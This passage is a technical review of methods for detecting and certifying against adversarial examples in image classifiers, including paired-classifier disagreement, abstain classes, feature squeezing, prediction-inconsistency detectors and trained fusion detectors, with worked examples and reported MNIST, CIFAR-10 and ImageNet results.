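The calculated ranges are usually too wide, because the method lets every number in a layer reach its extreme at once, even when no single image could cause that. It therefore never certifies a vulnerable image, but it fails to certify some safe ones. Wong and Kolter calculate a different outer limit on the network's outputs, with the same one-sided error.

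Jonas and Evans extended certification from one classifier to several. They call a group of classifiers unanimity-robust for an image x with correct label t if there is no altered image x′ within the budget ε for which

M₁(x′) = M₂(x′) = … = Mₙ(x′) ≠ t

where Mᵢ(x′) is the label from classifier i. For a pair, this means that no image within the budget gets the same wrong label from both classifiers. The definition allows the system to reject altered images, and even the original. Two classifiers that never agreed would meet it for every image, so a certified share, like a detection rate, means little without the false rejection rate.

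The easiest way to certify a pair of classifiers is to certify one of them. If either classifier gives the correct label to every image within the budget, the two can't agree on a wrong label. But this method misses some cases where the pair is robust. Suppose one altered version of a photograph fools only the primary classifier, another fools only the second, and none fools both. The method can't certify the pair because neither classifier is robust on its own.

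Certifying the average of the two classifiers can cover such cases. Jonas and Evans prove that if averaging always gives the correct label within the budget, the pair is also unanimity-robust. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the two output vectors for an altered image x′, and let u be any wrong label. Because the average favours the correct label t,

Z₁(x′)ₜ + Z₂(x′)ₜ > Z₁(x′)ᵤ + Z₂(x′)ᵤ

If both classifiers had chosen u, each would have given u at least as high a value as t, and the right-hand side would be at least as large as the left. That contradicts the inequality, so at least one classifier did not choose u. The same argument applies to every wrong label and every image within the budget, so no such image gets the same wrong label from both classifiers. The classifier that does not choose u may differ from one label or image to another.

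The reverse doesn't hold. In the earlier example with averages of 3.5 for dog and 3.0 for cat, averaging returned the wrong label although the classifiers disagreed. For some images, averaging is also not a less strict test than certifying each classifier separately, although Jonas and Evans describe it as one. A classifier that is robust by a narrow margin can be outweighed in the average by one that is confidently wrong. A tester can run both methods and count an image as safe if either one certifies it.

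In *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) join two networks so that both receive the same image, then use a verification program to check whether any image within an L-infinity budget makes both networks wrong. The pair is unanimity-robust if no such image exists. Even when one does, the networks may give different wrong labels, in which case comparing the labels would catch it.

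Amir and colleagues repeat the check around many images that all the networks label correctly. A pair's mutual error score is the share of these images with a joint error nearby. They use the scores to choose members for groups of five networks that average their outputs, but an operator could also use them to choose a second classifier.

### Certified results on handwritten digits

Jonas and Evans tested their method on MNIST with an L-infinity budget of 0.1. To make the networks differ, they trained each one to resist attacks on particular digits. In their best pair, one network protected 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, and the other protected 0, 1, 4, 7 and 9. They grouped the digits by how easily an attack could turn one into another. The first network was certifiably robust on 74.0% of images of the digits it protected, but on only 38.1% of all images. They also used a group of ten networks, each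 of which protected one digit.

| System | Certified | Wrong label on unaltered images | Rejected unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network that protects all digits | 72.7% | 5.0% | None |
| Best pair, unanimity | 77.3% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Best pair, averaging | 78.1% | 3.0% | None |
| Ten networks, unanimity | 85.4% | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Ten networks, averaging | 85.6% | 1.5% | None |

A certificate for the average also holds under unanimity, so the true shares under unanimity are at least 78.1% for the pair and 85.6% for the ten networks. Going from two networks to ten takes five times the computation for a modest gain, and Jonas and Evans got almost the same result with five networks, 85.3% under averaging.

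The table also lets us estimate how many of the rejected images averaging would have labelled correctly. The two rules return the same label whenever the networks agree, so any difference in their errors must come from the rejected images. For the best pair, averaging mislabelled 3.0% of unaltered images and unanimity mislabelled 1.5%. Unanimity rejected 6.0% of the images, so averaging would have mislabelled about 1.5 percentage points of these and labelled the other 4.5 points correctly. Unanimity therefore lost about three right answers for each error it avoided. For the ten networks, the ratio is about six to one, because the system rejected 9.7% of images to avoid errors on 1.4%.

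Jonas and Evans also tried a pair in which one network resisted changes into even digits and the other resisted changes into odd digits. They could certify only 35.6% of images for this pair. They suggest the evaluation is biased against such networks because it lets the attack turn a digit into any other digit.

This pair might do better on a finer test that treats odd and even labels separately. The network that resisted changes into odd digits had certificates against every wrong odd label for 86.5% of images. If its partner did as well against even labels, both certificates would hold for at least 73% of images. On those images, the two networks could not agree on a wrong label, because one could not output a wrong odd label and the other could not output a wrong even label.

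Jonas and Evans certified 85.6% of MNIST images with ten networks, but Wong and Kolter had already certified more than 94% with one convolutional network, whose provable error was below 5.8% at the same L-infinity budget. Differences in architecture or training may explain the gap. Jonas and Evans's results show that using several networks can improve on the single network they trained for comparison, but not on the best single network available.

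The other limitation is scale. Jonas and Evans first tried an exact method based on mixed integer programming, which searches for the smallest change that fools a network. It was practical only for shallow networks without convolutional layers. Even after adversarial training, those networks had robust accuracies of only 23% and 28% at a budget of 0.02, and the verifier didn't always finish within the 240-second limit per image. The faster method used for the table handled somewhat larger networks, but Jonas and Evans still call them "tiny models", and all their results are for MNIST.

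Larger groups are even harder to verify. Amir and colleagues note that the difficulty of verification grows exponentially with network size, and joining several networks creates one several times larger. They checked pairs to avoid verifying whole groups, and tested only on images of digits and clothing.

On harder tasks, requiring all the networks to agree could also reject too many legitimate inputs to be practical. Jonas and Evans suggest treating related classes as equivalent or letting a small fraction of the networks disagree. With only two networks, any disagreement involves half the group, so only treating related classes as equivalent would help.

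### Certified detectors with a rejection class

Later work on certified detection built the reject option into a single network. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) did this in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* because, they note, adaptive attacks had broken most earlier detectors. Their network has one output for each ordinary class and an extra "abstain" output, and it rejects the input if "abstain" has the largest logit.

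To certify an image with correct label y, the method has to show that for every wrong label k and every altered image within the budget,

max(z_y − z_k, z_a − z_k) ≥ 0

where z_y, z_k and z_a are the logits for the correct label, the wrong label and abstain. In other words, either the correct label or abstain must score at least as high as every wrong label. The guarantee resembles unanimity-robustness, since the attacker gets a right answer or a rejection, but the network learns when to reject instead of relying on a partner to disagree.

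The training loss has three parts. The first penalises errors on unaltered images, and the second penalises wrong labels on worst-case altered images. The third also uses worst-case altered images, but accepts either the correct label or an abstention, whichever the network is closer to giving. The weights on these parts set the balance between answering ordinary users and resisting attacks.

Baharlouei and colleagues extended the design to several abstain classes, because a single one may not capture every kind of altered image. With ten abstain classes on CIFAR-10, several captured the same images, and the network did worse than with one. Penalizing rarely used abstain classes fixed this, and the certified share rose by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST compared with a single abstain class.

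They also tested the networks against PGD, with a budget of 0.4 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. These results are measured under attack and are not certificates. The error on unaltered images counts every image that doesn't get its correct label, so it includes false rejections.

| Method | MNIST, unaltered error | MNIST, PGD success | CIFAR-10, unaltered error | CIFAR-10, PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
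| Interval bounds, no rejection | 2.27% | 6.68% | 50.51% | 65.23% |
| One abstain class | 4.74% | 4.15% | 55.60% | 63.63% |
| Several abstain classes | 4.97% | 3.91% | 56.44% | 60.29% |

On MNIST, the option to reject cut successful attacks by more than a third but doubled the share of unaltered images without a correct answer. On CIFAR-10, all three networks failed on more than half of unaltered images. The primary classifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far has no certificate but fails on fewer than 7%, and few services could accept so many more failures in exchange for a guarantee.

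There is also a theoretical limit on what rejection can add. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021), Tramèr proves that a robust detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is robust to changes up to half as large. Suppose a detector labels an unaltered image x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every image within distance ε of x. If an attacker changes x into an image x′ at most ε/2 away, the new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for it.

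The search always finds something, because x itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Anything else it finds is at most ε/2 from x′, and so at most ε from x, which means the detector's label for it must be correct. Searching every nearby image would take far too long, so detection may still be easier to compute. But a detector robust at a budget of 0.1 can exist only if a classifier robust at 0.05 on the same images also exists.

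The proof requires the detector to accept the unaltered image, so Tramèr counts rejecting a legitimate input as an error. When rejections count as errors, Jonas and Evans's ten networks, which must all agree to accept an input, have an error rate of 9.8% on unaltered digits, almost twice the 5.0% of their single network.

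## Comparing the probabilities the two classifiers give

A label shows which class a classifier found most probable, but not by how much. Suppose the primary classifier gives dog a probability of 0.90, while the second gives dog 0.36, frog 0.34 and cat 0.30. Both choose dog, so a rule that compares labels accepts the image, even though the second classifier puts dog only 0.02 ahead of frog. A rule that compares probabilities can reject this image. It can also accept an image when the labels differ but the probabilities are close.

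Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a cat. For the classes cat, dog and frog, the primary classifier gives the probabilities p₁ = (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) and the second classifier gives p₂ = (0.50, 0.40, 0.10). The primary classifier wrongly labels the photograph dog, and the second classifier labels it cat. The photograph can look more or less suspicious depending on which of the six probabilities the system compares.

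### Distance between the two outputs

The L1 distance adds up the differences over all K classes, ignoring their signs:

score(x) = |p₁(1) − p₂(1)| + … + |p₁(K) − p₂(K)|

For the cat photograph, the score is 0.20 + 0.20 + 0 = 0.40. The score is 0 when the outputs are identical and 2 when the classifiers assign probability 1 to different classes.

Xu and colleagues used this distance in feature squeezing, with p₁ as the network's output for the original image and p₂ as its output for a simplified copy. They made the copies by storing each colour value with fewer bits, by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours, or by averaging similar patches from across the image.

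Simplifying an image often undoes an attack. On CIFAR-10, several versions of the CW attack reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, but smoothing the attacked images with a 2-by-2 median filter raised it to between 83% and 88%. The network therefore usually gave very different outputs for an attacked image and its smoothed copy. The same filter lowered accuracy on legitimate images from 94.8% to 89.3%, so the outputs for some of those also changed a lot.

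No single kind of copy works against every attack. On MNIST, reducing the images to pure black and white exposed every CW attack that spread its changes over many pixels, but only about 56% of those that changed a few pixels drastically. Median filters did better on the latter. Since an operator doesn't know which attack to expect, Xu and colleagues compared the original with several copies and kept the largest distance:

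joint score = max(score with copy 1, score with copy 2, …)

They set each threshold so that no more than 5% of legitimate images exceeded it. On MNIST, the black-and-white copy alone detected 90.3% of successful attacks and the 2-by-2 median filter 86.8%, while the two together detected 98.2%. On CIFAR-10, the gain was much smaller:

| Copy of the CIFAR-10 image | Threshold | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
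| 5 bits per colour | 0.33 | 30.9% |
| Averaged patches | 0.29 | 49.0% |
| 2-by-2 median filter | 1.13 | 83.6% |
| All three, largest distance | 1.14 | 84.5% |

Xu and colleagues point out that taking the maximum may increase false rejections, because it uses the copy that most damages a legitimate image. A joint threshold can also miss attacks that one copy would detect alone. The thresholds in the table show that a distance of 0.60 is highly unusual for the 5-bit copy but ordinary for the median filter. Under the joint threshold of 1.14, an input with that distance on the 5-bit copy is rejected only if another copy's distance exceeds 1.14. On ImageNet, the 5-bit copy alone detected 95.7% of examples from one CW attack, while a combination that included it detected 91.5%.

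A distance score also misses attacks that still affect both outputs. The joint detector caught only 20.8% of FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10 and 55% of attacks by the basic iterative method. In *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Han, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested feature squeezing again with other networks. On ImageNet, feature squeezing had an AUC of 91.5% against PGD with a budget of 1/255, but 24.5% with a budget of 8/255. An AUC so far below 50% means that squeezing usually changed the output less for attacked images than for legitimate ones, so the attacked images looked less suspicious.

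### Support for the primary classifier's label

The fusion rule of Vashagh and Razavi-Far uses only the primary classifier's label, y₁, and the support score, p₂(y₁):

score(x) = 1 − p₂(y₁)

For the cat photograph, y₁ is dog and the second classifier gives dog 0.40, so the score is 0.60. The system needs only a label from the primary classifier, so that classifier can be a rented service that doesn't reveal its probabilities.

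The threshold determines how this rule differs from comparing labels. When the labels differ, p₂(y₁) can't exceed 0.5, so the score is at least 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 or lower therefore rejects every disagreement, along with some weak agreements. When the labels agree and there are ten classes, the shared label has a probability of at least 0.1, so the score is at most 0.9. A threshold above 0.9 therefore rejects only disagreements, and accepts those with lower scores. Between these limits, the rule can accept some disagreements and reject some agreements.

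Han and colleagues built the Prediction Inconsistency Detector (PID) on this score. They used it to protect a VGG19 network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. Both are convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image. The second classifier was ViT-L/16, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how they relate.

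They chose this pairing after looking at images that PGD had altered until the standard VGG19 labelled them "airplane". A standard ResNet34 also gave airplane a high probability, because the attack transferred from one convolutional network to the other. The vision transformer gave airplane a low probability, as did an adversarially trained ResNet34 and CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on images and text.

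The tests covered ten attack settings. PGD and AutoAttack, a bundle of attacks, each ran at budgets of 1/255 and 8/255. CW ran at two strengths, and DeepFool at one. The other three attacks didn't need the primary classifier's weights. Square queries the classifier for probabilities, Triangle Attack queries it for labels, and VNI-FGSM attacks a similar network and relies on the adversarial inputs transferring to the primary classifier. None of the ten took the second classifier into account.

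The table gives the average AUC over these settings. Han and colleagues adapted DiffPure for comparison. Their version cleans the image with a generative model and measures the L1 distance between the primary classifier's outputs before and after cleaning.

| Primary classifier | Feature squeezing | DiffPure | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 94.6% | 99.3% |
| Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 63.8% | 71.3% | 99.3% |
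| Standard, ImageNet | 76.1% | 92.8% | 98.3% |
| Adversarially trained, ImageNet | 67.3% | 67.4% | 96.8% |

EPS-AD, a detector that learns from attacked images, beat PID on the VNI-FGSM attack, by 100% to 92.2%, when tested with the adversarially trained ImageNet classifier. On the Square attack, EPS-AD reached only 66.0%, while PID reached 96.9%. An operator who can't predict the attack would probably prefer PID because its results varied less.

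PID's advantage over the other methods could come from the vision transformer and not from the score. Han and colleagues separated the two by trying four scores on the same pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers:

| Score | Standard primary classifier | Adversarially trained primary classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − p₂(y₁) | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| p₁(y₁) − p₂(y₁) | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| L1 distance, primary classifier's top three classes | 98.8% | 77.8% |
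| L1 distance, all classes | 99.0% | 78.9% |

With a standard primary classifier, the choice hardly matters, so most of the credit there belongs to the pairing. With an adversarially trained one, the L1 distance performs far worse. Han and colleagues explain that adversarial training makes a classifier less confident in general. Its probabilities then differ from those of a confident second classifier even on legitimate images, and they differ less on weak attacks. Two invented outputs for photographs of a cat show the effect:

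| Photograph | p₁ (cat, dog, frog) | p₂ (cat, dog, frog) | L1 distance | 1 − p₂(y₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Weakly attacked | (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) | (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The distance score rates the unaltered photograph as more suspicious than the attacked one because it counts the primary classifier's uncertainty as disagreement. The support score ranks them correctly. A distance score therefore tends to cause false rejections when one classifier is usually more confident than the other, even if they nearly always choose the same label.

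The support score has the opposite weakness because it depends entirely on the second classifier's confidence. If the second classifier spreads its probability over several similar breeds of dog, it gives the right breed little support, and the system may reject a correct answer. Han and colleagues saw something similar with CLIP on ImageNet. CLIP was less accurate on legitimate images, which made it a weaker second classifier, with an average AUC of 95.3% when paired with the standard ResNet50. However, CLIP needs no training images for the task, which is useful for the many organisations that lack them.

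PID's AUC figures are a poor guide to how often it would reject legitimate inputs in use. Han and colleagues attacked only images that the primary classifier had labelled correctly, and on ImageNet they drew their whole test sample from such images. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained VGG19 labels 74.2% of unaltered images correctly and the vision transformer 98.4%, so the two must disagree on at least 24.2% of unaltered images. An AUC of 99.3% would be hard to reach if the test included those images, so it probably covers only images that VGG19 labels correctly.

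In use, PID would reject many of the others, and most of those rejections would prevent a wrong answer. It is also odd to use the transformer only as a check when it is the more accurate classifier. An operator able to run it on every input might do better to return its label, although attackers would then target the transformer.

Han and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows both classifiers. The attack picks a wrong label t and looks for a change r that pushes both classifiers towards it:

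min over r of L(f(x + r), t) + λL(g(x + r), t), with ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f is the primary classifier, g is the second classifier and L is the classification error. The weight λ sets how much the attack prioritizes fooling g. The attack used PGD with λ = 1 and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Primary classifier | AUC, ordinary PGD | AUC, attack on both |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 98.5% | 58.1% |
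| Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 87.2% |
| Standard, ImageNet | 98.5% | 79.3% |
| Adversarially trained, ImageNet | 96.2% | 86.0% |

With the standard CIFAR-10 classifier, PID did little better than chance. It did better with adversarially trained classifiers, but the CIFAR-10 one mislabels a quarter of unaltered images. Han and colleagues used only one weighting and one attack method, so a more persistent attacker might lower all four figures.

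They call this attacker an idealised case, since few outsiders know the whole system. That argument is weaker for ImageNet, where the second classifier is a public download that an attacker could guess. Vashagh and Razavi-Far adversarially trained their second classifier to address this weakness.

### Coupled confidences

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) starts from a classifier's true confidence, which is the probability it gives to the correct label y, or p₁(y). No deployed system could compute this score, because that requires the correct label. The classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its own label, p₁(y₁). For the cat photograph, the confidence is 0.60 and the true confidence is 0.30.

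When the classifier's confidence exceeds 1/2, its true confidence is above 1/2 for every right answer and below 1/2 for every wrong one. If the classifier is right, y₁ and y are the same label, so the two confidences are equal. If it is wrong, the wrong label has more than half of the probability, which leaves less than half for the correct label. This holds whatever caused the error, so it covers attacks, blurred photographs and ordinary mistakes.

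A classifier's true confidence is the probability it gives to the correct class. Below 1/2, this value does not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose two classifiers see a photograph of a cat, and each lists the probability of "cat" first. One that gives (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) is right with a true confidence of 0.40, while one that gives (0.42, 0.43, 0.15) is wrong with a true confidence of 0.42.

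The correct label is unknown when a user submits an image. Using the second classifier's label, y₂, in its place adds nothing to a comparison of the two labels, because if p₁(y₁) is above 1/2, p₁(y₂) can be above 1/2 only when y₂ and y₁ are the same.

Pang and colleagues instead train a small network to estimate true confidence from the primary classifier's internal features. Its output A(x) lies between 0 and 1 and scales the confidence down:

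R(x) = p₁(y₁) · A(x)

They call R the rectified confidence. The ideal value of A is A* = p₁(y) / p₁(y₁), which makes R equal to the true confidence. When the label is right, A* is 1. For the cat photograph, A* is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50.

Their theorem applies when the estimate A is within ξ/2 of A* for a given image, where ξ is at least 0 and less than 1. (A second version limits the ratio between A and A* instead.) If the confidence is also above 1/(2 − ξ), then R is above 1/2 when the label is right and below 1/2 when it is wrong. An operator who applied both cut-offs would make no errors on images that meet these conditions.

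Let c be the confidence. If the label is right, A is at least 1 − ξ/2, so R is at least c(1 − ξ/2), which is above 1/2 because c is above 1/(2 − ξ). If the label is wrong, the true confidence is at most 1 − c and the error in A adds at most cξ/2, so R is at most 1 − c(1 − ξ/2), which is below 1/2 for the same reason.

The worse the estimate, the more confident the classifier has to be before the guarantee applies. These are the consequences for the cat photograph, where the confidence is 0.60 and the correct verdict is to reject:

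| Estimate A | ξ | Confidence needed | R | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.36 | Rejected, with a guarantee |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.42 | Rejected, without a guarantee |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.54 | Accepted, so the attack succeeds |

An estimator that outputs 0.5 for every image is off by 0.5 on each correctly labelled image, which corresponds to ξ = 1. The theorem would then require a confidence above 1, which is impossible, so it gives no guarantee for this estimator.

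If an operator requires a confidence above 0.8, the guarantee covers every image for which ξ is below 0.75, but the operator can't tell which images these are, because calculating ξ requires the correct label. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that only about half of the adversarial images in one of their CIFAR-10 tests qualified for the guarantee. An attacker can also search for images on which the estimate is badly wrong, and the theorem does not apply to these.

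Pang and colleagues set the rejection threshold to accept at least 95% of correctly labelled images, then measured accuracy on the images that remained. Against PGD, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 labelled 53.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with no rejection. Rejecting by confidence raised accuracy to 57.2%, and rejecting by true confidence would have raised it to 88.8%. In a test with a longer PGD attack, rectified confidence, the learned estimate of true confidence, reached 58.2%, and plain confidence reached 57.3%. The learned estimate therefore captured only a small part of the gain possible if the correct label were known.

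Fooling the estimator as well as the classifier required a larger change to the image. With the CW attack on CIFAR-10, the smallest change that fooled both was about 39/255, compared with about 15/255 for the classifier alone. However, an attack counted as fooling the estimator only if R was above its median for the training images. A system with that threshold would reject roughly half of ordinary images. At a threshold that users would tolerate, the attack would be easier.

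The theorem doesn't depend on where A comes from, so a system with two classifiers could use the support score p₂(y₁) as A. For the cat photograph, R would then be 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, and the system would reject the photograph. If the attack transferred and the second classifier gave dog a probability of 0.90, R would be 0.54 and the system would accept the photograph, as in the last row of the table.

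### Adding scores by their ranks

Combining several scores may catch attacks that a single score misses, but the scores often have different ranges. In feature squeezing on CIFAR-10, about 5% of legitimate images had a distance above 0.33 for the 5-bit copy, and about 5% had a distance above 1.13 for the median filter. Adding the raw distances, or taking the larger, lets the median filter dominate the combined score. Replacing each distance with its rank among legitimate images removes this imbalance, because 0.33 and 1.13 then count as equally unusual.

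*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) uses ranks to combine two scores from inside a single network. The researchers had found that an attack's effect tends to grow abruptly at a few layers. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, growth in at least one layer exceeded a limit set from harmless changes for an average of 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered images. The largest jump accounted for about 70% of the total growth.

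Their layer score comes from small networks trained only on legitimate images to reconstruct the outputs of earlier layers from the output of the last inner layer. The score depends on the average reconstruction error and on how concentrated the errors are in a few layers. Their logit score resembles feature squeezing. It compares the network's label for the image with its probabilities for slightly transformed copies, then divides the difference by the change in the network's inner activity. It also gives more weight to images on which the network is unsure.

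The two scores have no common unit, so Yun and colleagues convert each of them in the same way. Given a score s and n scores from legitimate images, they compute

u = (number of legitimate scores ≤ s, plus ½) / n

and keep u between 1/(2n) and 1 − 1/(2n). They then find z, the point on a standard bell curve that has a share u of the area below it. A score in the middle of the legitimate range gives z = 0, and one above 97.5% of legitimate scores gives about 1.96. The final score is the sum of the squares:

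total = z₁² + z₂²

The same method works for scores from two classifiers. Suppose the cat photograph's L1 distance of 0.40 is at least as high as 900 of 1,000 legitimate distances, and its support-based score of 0.60 is at least as high as 985 of 1,000 legitimate scores. The z values are about 1.28 and 2.18, and their squares add up to about 6.4. The operator still needs a threshold for this total. Yun and colleagues set theirs using a separate group of legitimate images.

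Squaring makes the total large when either score is extreme, so one extreme score can be enough to reject an image. But squaring also discards the sign, so a score lower than 98.5% of legitimate scores adds as much to the total as one higher than 98.5% of them. With the L1 distance, the system could therefore reject an image because the two classifiers agree unusually well.

If the two scores were independent, about a quarter of false rejections would be of images that score below the middle of the range on both. If the scores rise and fall together, as the L1 distance and the support-based score probably do, the share would be closer to half. Setting negative z values to zero before squaring would prevent these rejections. The argument for keeping the negative values is that an attacker who tries too hard to make the classifiers agree might produce a suspiciously low score.

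Ranks also don't show how far a score exceeds the highest legitimate one. With 1,000 legitimate images, every score above that maximum gets z = 3.29 and adds about 10.8 to the total. With 100 images, it adds only 6.6, so a small sample can make a blatant attack look mildly unusual.

Putting the scores on the same scale also gives them equal weight, even when one is nearly useless. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues detected only 1.3% of attacks by comparing images with copies reduced to 1 bit per colour, because that much simplification changed the network's output for legitimate images too. Adding the scores by rank would give this one as much influence as the score from the median filter, which detected 83.6%. To decide which score deserves more weight, the operator needs examples of attacks as well as legitimate images.

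## Training a third model to combine the outputs

An operator who has examples of attacks doesn't need to choose a formula for comparing the two classifiers. The system can join their outputs into one list of numbers and pass it to a small third model, the detector, which learns from legitimate and attacked images to answer "normal" or "adversarial". With K classes, the list is

v = (p₁(1), …, p₁(K), p₂(1), …, p₂(K))

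so two ten-class classifiers give the detector 20 numbers. Each training example is one such list, labelled 0 for a legitimate image or 1 for an attacked one. The detector does not receive the image itself.

### What training adds to a fixed score

Suppose the two classifiers disagree about two photographs of cats:

| Photograph | p₁ (cat, dog, truck) | p₂ (cat, dog, truck) | L1 distance | 1 − p₂(y₁) |
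|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.35, 0.60, 0.05) | (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| B | (0.35, 0.05, 0.60) | (0.60, 0.05, 0.35) | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Suppose the two classifiers split between cat and dog on photograph A, and between cat and truck on photograph B. Both fixed scores rate the photographs as equally suspicious. On ordinary photographs, good classifiers sometimes split between cat and dog but hardly ever between cat and truck. If the training examples reflect this, a trained detector can accept A and reject B, which avoids falsely rejecting a legitimate user's photograph. This also helps an attacker, because the detector becomes less likely to reject a cat photograph altered to be classified as a dog than one altered to be classified as a truck.

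A detector must be non-linear to detect disagreement from the classifiers' joined outputs. A linear detector multiplies each output by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose each classifier always gives its predicted label a probability of 1. The scores for "cat, cat" and "dog, dog" then add up to the same total as the scores for "cat, dog" and "dog, cat", because each pair of cases uses the same four weights once, so no threshold can put both agreements on one side and both disagreements on the other.

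A detector can also learn from the raw logits. *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (2019) reports that attacks leave "fingerprints" in a network's logits and that PGD usually raises the average logit. Softmax removes this clue because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

A fixed rule can take class pairs into account too, if the operator keeps a separate threshold for each pair. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) starts from a method that does this with one network, by checking how random noise in the image changes the network's logits. The paper replaces the thresholds with a second, small neural network that receives the combined list of logits for the original and noisy images. The small network can respond to any unusual pattern in the logits, while the thresholds only test for movement towards the correct label.

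*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman et al., 2017) provides early evidence that training a model to combine scores helps. It computed two scores from one network: how much the network's predictions varied when parts of it were randomly switched off, and how closely its internal response to an input resembled its responses to training images. A logistic regression, which learns a weight for each score, detected attacks better than either score alone.

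### Joining the probabilities of two classifiers

Monteiro and colleagues applied this idea to their VGG16 and ResNet50 pair on CIFAR-10, and to a small convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron on MNIST. Their detector was a support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which compares a new list v with stored training lists vᵢ:

score(v) = b + Σ aᵢ exp(−γ‖v − vᵢ‖²)

The weight aᵢ is positive if training example i was attacked and negative if it was legitimate. The constant γ controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance, b is a learned constant, and a score above zero means "adversarial". Suppose γ is 5 and the training data include a legitimate image with the same outputs as photograph A. That example contributes its full weight towards accepting A but only 2% of its weight towards accepting B, so the detector can accept inputs with one kind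 of disagreement without also accepting those with the other.

Monteiro and colleagues built a separate set of 10,000 images for each of seven kinds of alteration. Four were attacks that use gradients: FGSM, its iterative version IGSM, DeepFool, and JSMA, which changes the pixels that most affect the output. The others were blurring and two kinds of random noise. They altered about half the images in each set, picking one of the two classifiers at random for each image and increasing the distortion until that classifier made a mistake. They trained the detector on nine tenths of a set and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every image had been used in a test.

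Accuracy was 91% to 93% on the gradient attacks and 93% to 98% on the other alterations. The paper gives no false rejection rate, but because about half the images were attacked, it follows from the accuracy and the detection rate:

false rejection rate = 1 + detection rate − 2 × accuracy

For FGSM on CIFAR-10, accuracy and the detection rate are both 0.93, so the false rejection rate is 1 + 0.93 − 1.86 = 0.07, or about 7%. The same calculation gives the other rates. Rounding in the published figures could shift each rate by up to 1.5 percentage points.

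| Attack | Detection, MNIST | False rejections, MNIST | Detection, CIFAR-10 | False rejections, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 93% | 7% | 93% | 7% |
| IGSM | 92% | 10% | 94% | 8% |
| JSMA | 93% | 9% | 97% | 11% |
| DeepFool | 91% | 7% | 91% | 9% |

These rates are high for a system that ordinary people use, and they would probably be higher on new images. All the images came from the data used to train the two classifiers. Networks usually label their training images more accurately than new ones, so the classifiers would have disagreed on fewer legitimate images than they would in actual use.

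Monteiro and colleagues compared their detector with published results for feature squeezing and for the ensemble of Bagnall and colleagues. On DeepFool images from CIFAR-10, their detector caught 91%, while feature squeezing caught 77.4% and the ensemble caught 42.6%. Part of the gain comes from a looser standard for rejection, since the other two systems rejected only about 5% of legitimate images. Those systems also faced attacks on different networks.

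The attacks also made the detector's task easier. Each targeted only one of the two models, so the training data contained no examples designed to make both agree on a wrong label. Stopping each attack at the first mistake may have helped too, because an image that has only just crossed a class boundary tends to leave the attacked classifier unsure. A detector could learn to recognise that uncertainty instead of the disagreement. Monteiro and colleagues did not test a detector on one classifier's output alone, which would have shown how much the second classifier contributed.

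Each detector was also tested on alterations missing from its training data. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on one gradient attack were 89% to 93% accurate on the others, almost as good as on the attack they were trained on. On MNIST the range was 78% to 92%, with the lowest figure for a detector trained on FGSM and tested on JSMA. Training on blurred images worked much worse. On MNIST, that detector was only 54% accurate on DeepFool, close to guessing. The four gradient attacks may give the detector similar inputs because each one pushes an image just past a single classifier's decision boundary. If so, detecting a new one is a fairly easy test.

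### A second classifier for wavelet-transformed images

Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain*, designed a second classifier, the dual, to react to attacks differently from the first, the primal. Their design is based on the shape of the decision boundary, the set of images for which a classifier is tied between two classes. Around an ordinary image, the boundary is nearly flat in most directions but sharply curved in a few, and attacks tend to cross it at the curved parts because a small change is enough there. A dual classifier whose boundary is different in those places but similar elsewhere should disagree with the primal mainly on attacked images.

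A network trained directly for this would tend to overfit, so Tian and colleagues change its input. A wavelet transform splits an image into four smaller ones: a smoothed version and three that contain detail in different directions. The method adds the four together with learned weights and trains the second classifier on the result. This classifier has the same architecture as the primary one except for its input size.

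With the simplest wavelet, each block of four pixels a, b, c and d becomes one number, such as a + 0.5b + 0.3c + 0.2d. If an attack lowers a by 0.01 and raises b by 0.02, that number doesn't change. The primary classifier can respond to the altered pixels, but the second classifier's input stays the same. Tian and colleagues used a longer wavelet that mixes more pixels, but it discards information in the same way.

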